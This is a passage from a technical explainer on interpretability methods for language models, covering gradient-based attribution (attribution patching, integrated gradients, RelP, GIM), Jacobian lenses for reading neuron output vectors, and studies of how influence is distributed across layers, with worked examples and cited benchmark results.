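Zhang and Wang instead computed the true second-order term, which takes one more backward pass. They also split the change into five steps and corrected each one. For the five most important attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average error from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of true effects on the "Mary and John" task. On factual prompts, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

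The correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% for neurons measured before the nonlinearity, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons measured after it. Zhang and Wang think this is because the output is already nearly linear in the later measurement. Kramár and colleagues measured neurons after the nonlinearity for the same reason. A second-order term can't correct for a sharp threshold. In the worked example, the second derivative at a = 2 is zero, so the estimate stays at 7.

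An estimate may be unreliable when its second-order term is large relative to its first-order term. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. This flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with its average along the path from a′ to a:

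score = (a − a′) × the average of ∂Y/∂a between a′ and a.

In the worked example, the gradient is 0.5 while a goes from 0 to 1 and 3.5 while it goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 2, and multiplying it by the change in a, which is also 2, gives 4, the true total effect. For a single neuron this always works, because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a limited number of points. Ten evenly spaced points, from 0.2 to 2, give the right answer here, but five, from 0.4 to 2, give 4.6.

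Computing an exact answer for every neuron requires a separate path for each one, which takes most of the compute that patching would. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-step paths for each attention head in an 8-billion-parameter model take about 25 GPU-days per task, and Llama 3.1 8B has more than 400 times as many neurons as heads.

Researchers therefore usually move many activations along their paths together, so that each step needs only one backward pass for all of them. The scores then no longer measure the effect of changing one neuron alone. For example, the two redundant neurons from earlier together raise a logit by min(1, a + b). When both activations are 1, the gradient is zero, and ablating either neuron does nothing. If both activations rise from 0 to 1 together, each neuron's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each gets a score of 0.5. The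 scores add up to 1, the effect of ablating both. Such scores are useful for finding redundant neurons, but they would mislead someone who planned to change only one of them.

In deep models, the gradient can also vary so much along the path that averaging it over a few points gives a noisy result. Arora and colleagues looked for another method because of this noise and the computation required.

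### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, changed the backward pass instead of averaging over many of them. Their method, short for relevance patching, leaves the model's output as it is but replaces the nonlinear operations with linear ones when computing gradients. For a gated model such as Llama, the procedure of Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, is:

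1. Run the model normally and store its activations.
2. Treat the scale of every normalisation as a constant.
3. Write SiLU(z) as z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and treat σ(z) as a constant.
4. Treat the attention weights as constants, so that each head copies a fixed mixture of earlier positions.
5. Halve the gradient where a gated neuron multiplies its gate input by its other input.
6. Backpropagate from the chosen logit and multiply each neuron's gradient by its activation, or by the difference between its activations on two prompts.

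The halving prevents double counting. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input x = 3 feeds two factors, 4x and 5x. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, and multiplying it by x gives 360, twice the drop in the product when x goes to zero. Halving gives the correct 180. But halving is only correct when the input feeds both factors equally. If a neuron supplies all of one factor and none of the other, removing it still lowers the product by 180, but the halved score is 90.

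With these rules, the scores of the inputs add up to the output, a property called completeness. In a model without bias terms, such as Llama, the scores of all the token embeddings add up to the logit. Without the halving, a route's share would double at each gated layer the route passed through.

Completeness doesn't guarantee that a score predicts the result of an ablation. In the worked example, RelP gives the first neuron a score of 7, just as attribution patching does, and gives the later neuron's bias, which is −1, a score of −3. The two scores add up to the logit of 4, but ablating the first neuron lowers the logit by 4, not 7.

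Even so, RelP predicts the effects of real patching much better than attribution patching does in most models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on MLP layer outputs, using 100 prompts for the "Mary and John" task. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the effects of real patching.

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
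| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and RelP did slightly worse on them in GPT-2 Small. The result for Qwen2 7B, the largest model Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, is a reason for caution about larger models. They scored whole layers on one task, so the correlations don't show how accurate RelP is for single neurons. They did not treat the attention weights as constants in these tests.

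### What the constants leave out

Holding each quantity constant removes a route by which a neuron can affect the output. With the normalisation scale fixed, the RelP score of a last-layer neuron equals its direct logit attribution. The score therefore misses most of the effect of an entropy neuron, which acts mainly through the scale. Edin and colleagues object that fixing the attention weights, which leaves out changes in where heads attend, can discard crucial information.

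The estimate includes only part of a neuron's effect on later gates. The gated neuron from earlier has a gate input of 3, another input of 2 and an activation of about 5.7. If an earlier neuron lowers the gate input to −1, the activation falls by about 6.3. With σ fixed at its value for a gate input of 3, the predicted fall is 7.6, and halving reduces this to 3.8, which is less than the actual fall.

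Using constants in this way lets us rewrite a whole model as a linear map for one input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other open models. With the nonlinear parts held constant, backpropagation gives one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary Jacobian, which lets the nonlinear parts change with the input, doesn't reproduce the output.

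The match is so close because the map rewrites a calculation the model has already done. For example, y = x² can be written as y = 3x at x = 3 by holding one factor constant at 3. This gives exactly 9 at x = 3, but its slope there is 3 instead of 6, and at x = 2 it gives 6 instead of 4. Golden likewise notes that the map holds only at the input that produced it, not at nearby inputs. The Jacobian lenses in the next section average over many inputs instead.

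Methods also differ in how they do the rewriting. In SwiGLU layers, Golden holds the whole SiLU factor constant, so the gradient passes only through the other input and no halving is needed. If a neuron affects only a later neuron's gate, RelP assigns it half credit for that effect and Golden's map assigns it none, yet both methods reproduce the output. An exact total is therefore weak evidence that the individual shares are right, and only interventions can test those shares.

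### Tests on subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons with the highest scores can account for a behaviour of the unmodified model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences of four types, such as "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers like", and measured the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They paired each sentence with one that required the other form. For each type, they computed the scores from 300 pairs and tested the neurons on 40 others.

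A circuit consisted of the k neurons with the highest scores, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. To evaluate it, they mean-ablated all neurons outside it. Write m(C) for the resulting logit difference, m(M) for that of the intact model, and m(∅) for the difference when every neuron is ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(M) − m(∅)).

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. It differs from the completeness of attribution scores, and lower values are better. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every neuron ablated. If ablating everything outside the circuit leaves the difference at 4.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating only the circuit lowers the difference to 1.2, its completeness is 0.05.

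Much of the earlier work on MLP neurons used "neuron" to mean an entry of the layer's output, after the down projection. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of activations before the down projection were about 100 times smaller at similar scores. They suspect this is because the nonlinearity gives individual hidden units a special status. The result was the same in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

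They then compared ways of choosing the neurons. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. RelP closed this gap, selecting the roughly 200 neurons mentioned earlier, which have nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, with one backward pass instead of the ten used by integrated gradients. RelP also found smaller circuits than integrated gradients when the scores came from single sentences, with zero as the baseline instead of the counterpart's activation. This version of RelP selected the neurons for the "Texas" circuit.

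A circuit of 200 neurons is tiny in a model with about 459,000 neurons at each position. But the attention layers keep working in this test, and every ablated neuron still adds its average contribution. The 200 neurons are enough to determine which verb form the model prefers when the rest of the model behaves as it usually does on such sentences, but they couldn't produce the verb alone.

RelP's advantage is also less clear on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method ranks attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. One of its measures is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1 8B, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both averaged 0.08, while the best version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10.

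### Newer methods

Edin and colleagues identified another reason gradients can be too small. Suppose an attention head divides its weight equally between two tokens and copies the same information from both. Lowering either token's attention score shifts weight to the other, so the head's output doesn't change. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, even though lowering both scores would change the output. As a result, gradients underestimate the influence of neurons that help set these scores.

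Their remedy, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), computes the softmax gradient as though the head's attention were more evenly spread. This gives more weight to tokens with different information and stops the gradient from vanishing. GIM also holds the normalisation scale constant and halves gradients at multiplications, including those inside attention. On the same benchmark, its faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes, was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for attribution patching. A value above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to the full model. When scored by distance from 1, GIM and integrated gradients did about equally well.

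GIM estimates the effect of changing several attention scores at once, so it is less suitable for predicting the effect of a single change. When Zhang and Wang used it to predict the effect of patching one attention head, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the scores directly. Each component starts with a score of zero. At every training step, the method picks a random number k and uses the current scores to decide what fraction of each component to keep, so that the fractions add up to k. It takes the rest of each activation from the same component's activation on a paired prompt. It then measures how well the model still gives the original answer and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Because k varies, the method produces a single ranking that works for both small and large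 circuits.

The method's average faithfulness was 5.6 on the benchmark's official test, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It also had the highest average when the components were individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. However, large circuits dominate this average, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25. Integrated gradients did about as well for some kinds of component on a measure that rewards small circuits that still give the right answer. The weaker gradient methods' rankings largely agreed with the trained one on attention heads and differed mainly on MLP layers.

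After one step of simple gradient descent, the new method's expected scores are a version of integrated gradients, and further training improves them. But the method takes thousands of training steps for each task and gives one ranking for the whole dataset, whereas RelP scores every neuron on a single prompt with one backward pass.

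## Jacobian lenses, which average the effect of later layers

RelP and the other gradient methods score neurons on particular prompts. A Jacobian lens instead averages the effect of a direction in the residual stream over many unrelated texts, including its effect through later layers. Once researchers have fitted a lens to a model, they can list the tokens that a neuron's output vector tends to promote with one matrix multiplication.

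### How the lens works

The Jacobian of one vector with respect to another is the matrix of rates at which each entry of the first changes with each entry of the second. Let h_(l,i) be the residual stream after layer l at position i, and h_(final,j) the stream after the last layer at position j. A small change to h_(l,i) passes through all the remaining layers, and attention can carry its effects to later positions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average these effects into one matrix for each layer:

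J_l = E[∂h_(final,j)/∂h_(l,i)],

where E is the average over positions i, over all positions j from i onward, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pre-training text. To read a state h of the stream, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the usual final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(J_l·h)),

where norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. Sorting the scores gives a list of tokens that the state tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. They call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and introduced it in July 2026 to find concepts that Anthropic's Claude models represent but don't necessarily write down.

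If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens, which in effect leaves out anything the later layers add. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model has to identify the spider before it can predict anything about legs. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top concept in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25.

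A third method, the tuned lens, also uses one matrix per layer but trains it to match the model's final predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer before the model has computed it. The training objective encourages this, because if a state containing "spider" usually leads to "eight", a matrix that converts one into the other will match the final prediction well, even if later layers still have to compute "eight".

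### From an output vector to a list of tokens

A neuron in layer l adds a·w_out to the stream, so J_l·w_out is the average first-order change in the final stream per unit of activation. The score of a token t with unembedding vector u_t is then

u_t·(J_l·w_out),

where the direct path alone would give u_t·w_out. Here too, u_t includes the final normalisation's learned weights.

The direct path exists only at the neuron's own position, while later layers can respond there and at later positions. The matrix therefore has the form

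J_l = p·I + K_l,

where I is the identity matrix, p is the share of the average that comes from pairs of positions with j = i, and K_l is the average first-order response of all later layers. Multiplying by w_out and u_t gives p times the direct score plus a score for all indirect routes together. The single number doesn't reveal which route produced it, but comparing the J-lens list with the logit-lens list gives a rough idea.

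No later layers respond to the last layer's output, so K_l is zero there and the two lenses rank tokens identically. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in earlier ones. The Jacobian is computed only up to the final normalisation, so an entropy neuron in the last layer, which acts mainly by changing the normalisation scale, looks as unimportant with the J-lens as with direct logit attribution.

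Averaging over later positions hides how quickly an effect fades. Elie's *J-space, open models* split the average by distance in six open models, in experiments that an AI model largely designed and ran. A small change's effect at the next position was at most a quarter of its immediate effect, and only 3% to 6% in the deepest layers. Effects from early layers faded most slowly, so an early neuron's list may describe words that become more likely over a long stretch of text, which would make it a poor guide to the next token.

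### What the average removes

The earlier example shows how the J-lens differs from a gradient computed on one input. The target logit was 0.5a + 3·ReLU(a − 1), where the second term comes from a later neuron that switches on when a exceeds 1.

| Measure | Change in target logit per unit of activation |
|---|---|
| Direct path only | 0.5 |
| Gradient on an input where the later neuron is on | 3.5 |
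| Gradient on an input where it is off | 0.5 |
| Average gradient, later neuron on at 1 position in 5 | 1.1 |
| Average gradient, later neuron on at 1 position in 100 | 0.53 |
| Actual ablation from 2 to 0 | 2 |

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes that tendency with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. But averaging can hide the effects of individual neurons. Most neurons are nearly inactive on most text, and the average gives those positions the same weight as the few where the neuron fires strongly. If a later neuron responds only in those few contexts, as in the fifth row of the table, almost all of the indirect effect disappears from the average. Effects that promote a token in some contexts and suppress it in others can cancel completely.

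Elie notes that the matrix also depends on the texts used to compute the average, so a lens fitted to web pages might poorly describe a neuron's role in computer code.

Like attribution patching, the J-lens is a first-order method, so it is more useful for suggesting what a neuron does than for calculating how much to increase its activation.

Each direction in the lens also corresponds to a single token, so concepts that take several tokens to name are hard to identify. Tokens may not be able to name much of what the stream contains. Gurnee and colleagues approximated states of the stream by sums of up to about 25 J-lens directions, the number they found to be meaningfully active at a time. These sums accounted for at most 10% of the variance in any layer. A neuron's output vector can therefore contain much that a list of tokens doesn't show, such as information about grammar or the length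 of a line.

### Tests by intervention

A direction can produce a plausible list of words even if the model doesn't use it, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing the directions changed the answer. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the state's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby". In similar trials across fourteen categories, swaps moved the new item into the model's top five outputs 88% of the time.

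They then split each vector that represents a concept in the model into a sum of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet swapping along it brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainder with the change scaled to the same size.

These results are about what the model reports when asked, and ordinary text prediction can work differently. *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one while a Claude model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The swap evidently didn't reach the information that kept the text in Spanish, so a neuron could strongly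 affect ordinary predictions through content that the J-lens misses.

Swaps don't always work on questions that require reasoning either. In a systematic test, exchanging one concept for another, such as France for China, produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the paper's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and concludes that the J-lens is better than the logit lens for finding intermediate steps. This advantage doesn't seem to extend to every model, since the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in an informal replication attempt on GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues found that even in Claude, the logit lens captures much of the same structure as the J-lens, though less reliably in earlier layers.

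### Repairs for the early layers

In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are noisy and largely uninterpretable. Those layers may contain little that corresponds to words, or the lens may fail to detect what is there. The second explanation is plausible because a Jacobian from an early layer is a product of the local derivatives of many later layers, and errors can build up.

The R-lens, a 2026 variant, changes how the backward pass computes those derivatives. It uses RelP's rules for normalisation, SiLU and the multiplication in gated neurons. Unlike the version of RelP that Arora and colleagues used, it has no special rule for attention, so the derivatives still include the effect of changes in attention weights. It averages the derivatives as the J-lens does and produces a matrix of the same size.

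The R-lens's developers compared it with the J-lens on prompts with a known but unstated intermediate concept, such as "Mars" in a question about the color of the fourth planet from the Sun. They checked whether the concept was among the top ten tokens at each layer. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models they tried but did better in the others, with the largest gain in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens.

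The developers also removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the stream on 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens direction at all layers reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction did. The same was true for all but two smaller models when they removed directions only in the first half of the layers. So at least some early layers contain usable information that the J-lens doesn't detect.

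The R-lens gives clearer lists, but it no longer measures the true average rate of change. For a gated neuron with a gate input of 3, the SiLU factor rises by about 1.09 per unit of that input, but the R-lens rules use half of σ(3), or 0.48. The halving also gives routes through gated neurons less weight than routes that bypass them. This may partly explain why the lists are clearer, but it makes the R-lens better suited to identifying a neuron's likely effect than to measuring its size.

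Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the average is also noisy because some positions have very erratic gradients. A few such positions are enough to spoil it. For example, if 99 positions have a gradient of 1 and one has a gradient of −200, the average is about −1, which has the wrong sign for all but one position.

The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines these Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that produce poor readouts. The lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace J_l in the calculation for a neuron.

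In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's evaluations, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens did. They present this as a short update on developing work, to be treated like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Discarding clusters also changes what the lens measures, because the average may leave out contexts that have poor readouts but in which neurons still affect the output.

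Lens variants have multiplied quickly, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) is a guide to them. It loosely defines a lens as something that turns activations into output that is somewhat interpretable and "maybe causally relevant", and points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing lenses. The "maybe" matters because neither readable output nor a high benchmark score establishes what a particular neuron does on a particular prompt.

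### One neuron, two Johns

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to interpret the output vectors of individual neurons. They argue that what a neuron adds to the stream is often simpler than what activates it. Researchers had long considered single neurons hard to understand because many fire on several unrelated inputs.

The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes "John" both when the next word should begin the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it should name the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron has the same effect on next-token prediction in both cases, although its inputs seem to concern two unrelated subjects.

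This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron promotes the tokens that −w_out promotes. "John" is one of them, and someone who read only the top of the list for w_out would miss it.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A gated neuron could still promote two unrelated concepts at different times, such as names when its activation is positive and colours when it is negative.

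This seems to conflict with Avrahamy and colleagues' finding that most neurons mix several concepts. Both findings can hold if the concepts in a typical output vector are related, or if they lie at opposite ends of the list. The choice of lens may also matter, because a second concept with no single-token name would be hard to detect with the J-lens, and two concepts that share a token look like one. The tool and the evangelist are two concepts only if "concept" means the thing a word refers to rather than the word itself.

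In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. For neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal importance than the rest. Some had several distinct roles. For example, a neuron associated with Colorado had a rare second mode for "tornado".

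A neuron's output vector is the same every time, but it may affect later neurons differently in different contexts. Their method can detect these differences, which can't be seen from the vector alone. A J-lens readout averages over them, so it mostly reflects the effects that are common in the texts used to fit the lens.

### Moving an output vector to another layer

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that each output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They describe neurons as writing in an "approximately fixed basis". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

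The architecture guarantees some of this stability. Moving a neuron's contribution from layer 5 to layer 20 at the same position keeps it in the final sum, so its direct effect is the same at a given normalisation scale. Layers after 20 still receive it, but layers 6 to 20 no longer do. If the meaning survives the move, the neuron's main effect doesn't depend on those fifteen layers. Moving a contribution from layer 20 to layer 5 exposes it to those layers, and if its meaning survives, they mostly don't transform or cancel it.

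This finding seems at first to conflict with the lens's much worse readouts in early layers. If a vector means the same thing at layer 5 as at layer 25, we would expect the lens to work about equally well at both.

Errors in the J-lens probably partly explain its poor readouts at some layers. The R-lens produces coherent concepts from the same states where the J-lens produces mostly noise, so poor J-lens readouts are weak evidence that the representation itself is different at those layers.

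The two results also concern different things. In a fixed basis, each direction keeps its meaning across layers, but some directions may not be in use yet. The direction for "Japan" could mean the same thing throughout the model even if the stream contains nothing along it until some layer has computed where sushi comes from. A direction can also have a stable meaning without promoting any particular token. For example, it might represent "the current token is a verb" in every layer, and then no lens that outputs tokens would describe it well. This would also explain why applying the final unembedding to early states gives poor predictions.

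Finally, "most layers" leaves room for exceptions, and the first few layers are an obvious place to look for them.

If the basis really is fixed, one might be able to interpret an early neuron by multiplying its output vector by the J-lens matrix of a middle layer, where readouts are cleaner. The resulting list would estimate the vector's effect if it were added to the stream at that layer. It would leave out whatever the layers in between compute from the neuron's output, which could be most of the neuron's influence.

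## How influence is spread across layers and neurons

Most experiments on depth remove or reorder whole layers. One MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so a large effect from removing it could come from a few neurons or from thousands acting together.

### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer affects the layers after it. Here a layer means an attention layer together with the MLP that follows it. They ran a prompt and stored the residual stream h_l at the input of every layer l. Then they ran the prompt again without layer s, so that the next layer received exactly what layer s had received. For every later layer l, they compared what it added to the stream in the two runs:

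effect of s on l = |(h_(l+1) − h_l) − (h̄_(l+1) − h̄_l)| / |h_(l+1) − h_l|,

where h̄ is the stream in the second run. A value of 0 means that layer l added the same vector as before, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as the original vector. They took the maximum over token positions and prompts, because some late layers might matter only on rare occasions. The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They repeated them on the 8B and 405B versions and on three Qwen 3 models.

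Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B greatly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them. The late layers still affected the output probabilities about as much as the early ones, so they seem to make important contributions that are mostly independent of one another.

A second experiment skipped a layer only at positions up to a randomly chosen one and measured the effect at the positions after it. Layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later layers' computations at those positions, apart from a few at the very top, and little effect on the predictions there. A neuron in the upper half that fires on "nurse" is therefore unlikely to affect a word several tokens later, even though attention layers above it could carry its signal there.

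The logit lens begins to show predictions close to the final ones at roughly the depth where this influence on later tokens fades. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the model gathers and combines information, while the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

The growth of the residual stream explains part of this pattern. If a layer adds a vector of length 5 at a right angle to a stream of length 10, the stream turns by about 27 degrees. The same addition to a stream of length 50 turns it by only about 6 degrees. Later layers respond to the stream's direction, so the second addition affects them less. The final read-out scales both additions equally, because both are still in the sum when the normalisation divides it by a single scale. A late layer can therefore have a small effect on the layers after it but a normal direct effect on the output.

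In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's addition relative to the stream dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) likewise found that the average change shrinks with depth, but that the first and last layers rotate the stream by close to 90 degrees.

### How general the pattern is

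The boundary between the two halves depends on how one measures it. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) ran the same experiments on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and located the boundary in three ways. In the 32B model on GSM8K, layers switched from mostly erasing what was in the stream to mostly reinforcing it at 73% of the model's depth. The logit lens prediction got halfway to the final prediction, measured by KL divergence, at 91%, and its top five tokens began to overlap substantially with the final top five at 94%. Each fraction was fairly stable across model sizes, though Hu and colleagues say their logit lens measures are somewhat unstable.

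Neither group found that harder problems use more layers. Csordás and colleagues compared competition maths problems of different difficulty, and questions that need different numbers of reasoning steps. Hu and colleagues compared commonsense questions with school and competition maths, and ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length. But *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers are enough for easy predictions such as function words, while content words and recalled facts need later ones. The disagreement may come from averaging over tokens, since an answer to a hard maths problem also contains many easy tokens.

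Weak average influence among late layers doesn't rule out strong connections between particular late neurons. A measure of how much a whole layer's output changes could easily miss a chain of a few dozen neurons, like the one from Dallas to Texas to Austin in the "Texas" circuit. So that circuit may be consistent with the lack of evidence for step-by-step computation, even though the two seem to conflict.

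Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers barely used one another's results from earlier tokens. They accumulated information in the residual stream until about layer 40, where a single layer combined most of it. Csordás and colleagues warn that their findings might not hold outside the Llama and Qwen families.

How much one layer affects another also depends on how the model connects its layers. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs from scratch on the same data, with about 400 million parameters each. They calculated the same effect of one layer on another for 32-layer models, skipping only layers in the last three quarters. About 1% of the effects exceeded 0.45 in the standard design, compared with 7% with hyper-connections, which use several parallel residual streams, and 16% with full Attention Residuals, in which each layer receives a weighted average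 of all earlier outputs. Swapping two late layers changed the loss by more than 15% for 8% of pairs in the standard design, 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with Attention Residuals.

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use modified versions of these designs, and the modifications weaken the effect. The constrained form of hyper-connections was much less sensitive to swaps than the original. The block form of Attention Residuals was tested with Kimi K3's number of blocks. In the 32-layer model, each of the first eight layers in effect received only the token's embedding, without what the layers before it had added. Neurons in those layers could still influence later blocks but had little influence on one another. These were small models, so the result may not carry over to the large ones.

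### Stages of processing

The idea that layers at different depths do different work predates these measurements. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Excluding changes at the ends of the model, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting the first layer made the model's predictions nearly uninformative.

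They proposed four stages with blurred boundaries:

1. In detokenization, the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. In feature engineering, early and middle layers build up information about the text while making little progress towards a prediction.
3. In prediction ensembling, from about halfway, many components vote for plausible next tokens.
4. In residual sharpening, the last layers remove information that would blur the prediction.

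The first layer can have a special role without its neurons doing especially sophisticated work. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel within a layer, so the first MLP depends only on the current token. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Some of the damage from deleting it may come from giving later layers an abnormal input.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to trace detokenization more precisely, locating it at layer 1 of Llama2-7B. There, attention brings information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, and the MLP then combines it with the information already at that position. Neurons in that layer thus help determine which word the rest of the model works on, a large indirect effect even if none of them directly promotes a next token.

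For the later stages, Lad and colleagues also counted types of neuron. Neurons whose output vectors promote a particular set of tokens appeared around the middle of the model, and neurons that suppress a set of tokens outnumbered them near the end. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the classification covers only 1% to 5% of neurons, and it does not explain what the rest do.

### Enrichment and depletion

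Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 models with gated MLPs by comparing its input and output vectors. If the cosine between w_up and w_out is close to 1, the neuron adds more of a direction it detects, which they call enrichment. If the cosine is close to −1, the neuron removes some of that direction, which they call depletion. When the gate vector points in a different direction from both, the enrichment or depletion is conditional on what the gate detects. They counted cosines above 0.5 as clearly positive and those below −0.5 as clearly negative.

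In OLMo-7B, neuron 9766 in layer 28 detects signs that the next word is "well" and promotes it. The neuron fires strongly after "Oh". Neuron 9634 in layer 31 often removes the direction for "again" where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead".

In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons had output vectors aligned with at least one of their input vectors. The share reached half in layers 7 to 11 of 28. Across the model, more than 80% of the aligned neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_up and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons perform the feature engineering in the second stage, and that depletion neurons perform the sharpening in the last stage. The alignment is rarely close to perfect, so an enrichment neuron that detects "Ireland"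 may also add related information, such as "Dublin".

These findings are about weights, so they don't show how often a neuron fires or how much the output depends on it. Gerstner and Schütze left ablation tests to future work. The pattern may also be specific to gated models, since earlier studies of GPT-2 and OPT found depleting neurons mostly in early layers.

Whole layers appear to behave in nearly the opposite way. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of what each layer adds to the residual stream with the direction of the stream itself. After a short phase of reinforcement near the start, layers in the first half mostly erased what was already in the stream, while layers in the second half mostly reinforced it. Both research groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in models can't explain the contrast.

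The gate may explain part of it. Take an enrichment neuron whose output vector is c times its vector w_up, with c positive. Leaving out the normalisation, the dot product of its contribution with the stream x is

c·SiLU(w_gate·x)·(w_up·x)².

The square is never negative, so the sign depends on the gate. With c = 1 and w_up·x = 2, a gate input of 3 gives about 11.4, and the neuron reinforces the stream. A gate input of −1 gives about −1.1, and the same neuron erases a little of the stream. Eleven neurons with a gate input of −1 outweigh one with a gate input of 3. A layer full of enrichment neurons could therefore erase on balance if most of its gates are slightly negative at a given moment. Neither study tested this explanation, and attention layers also contribute to the whole-layer figures.

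### What a few early neurons can do

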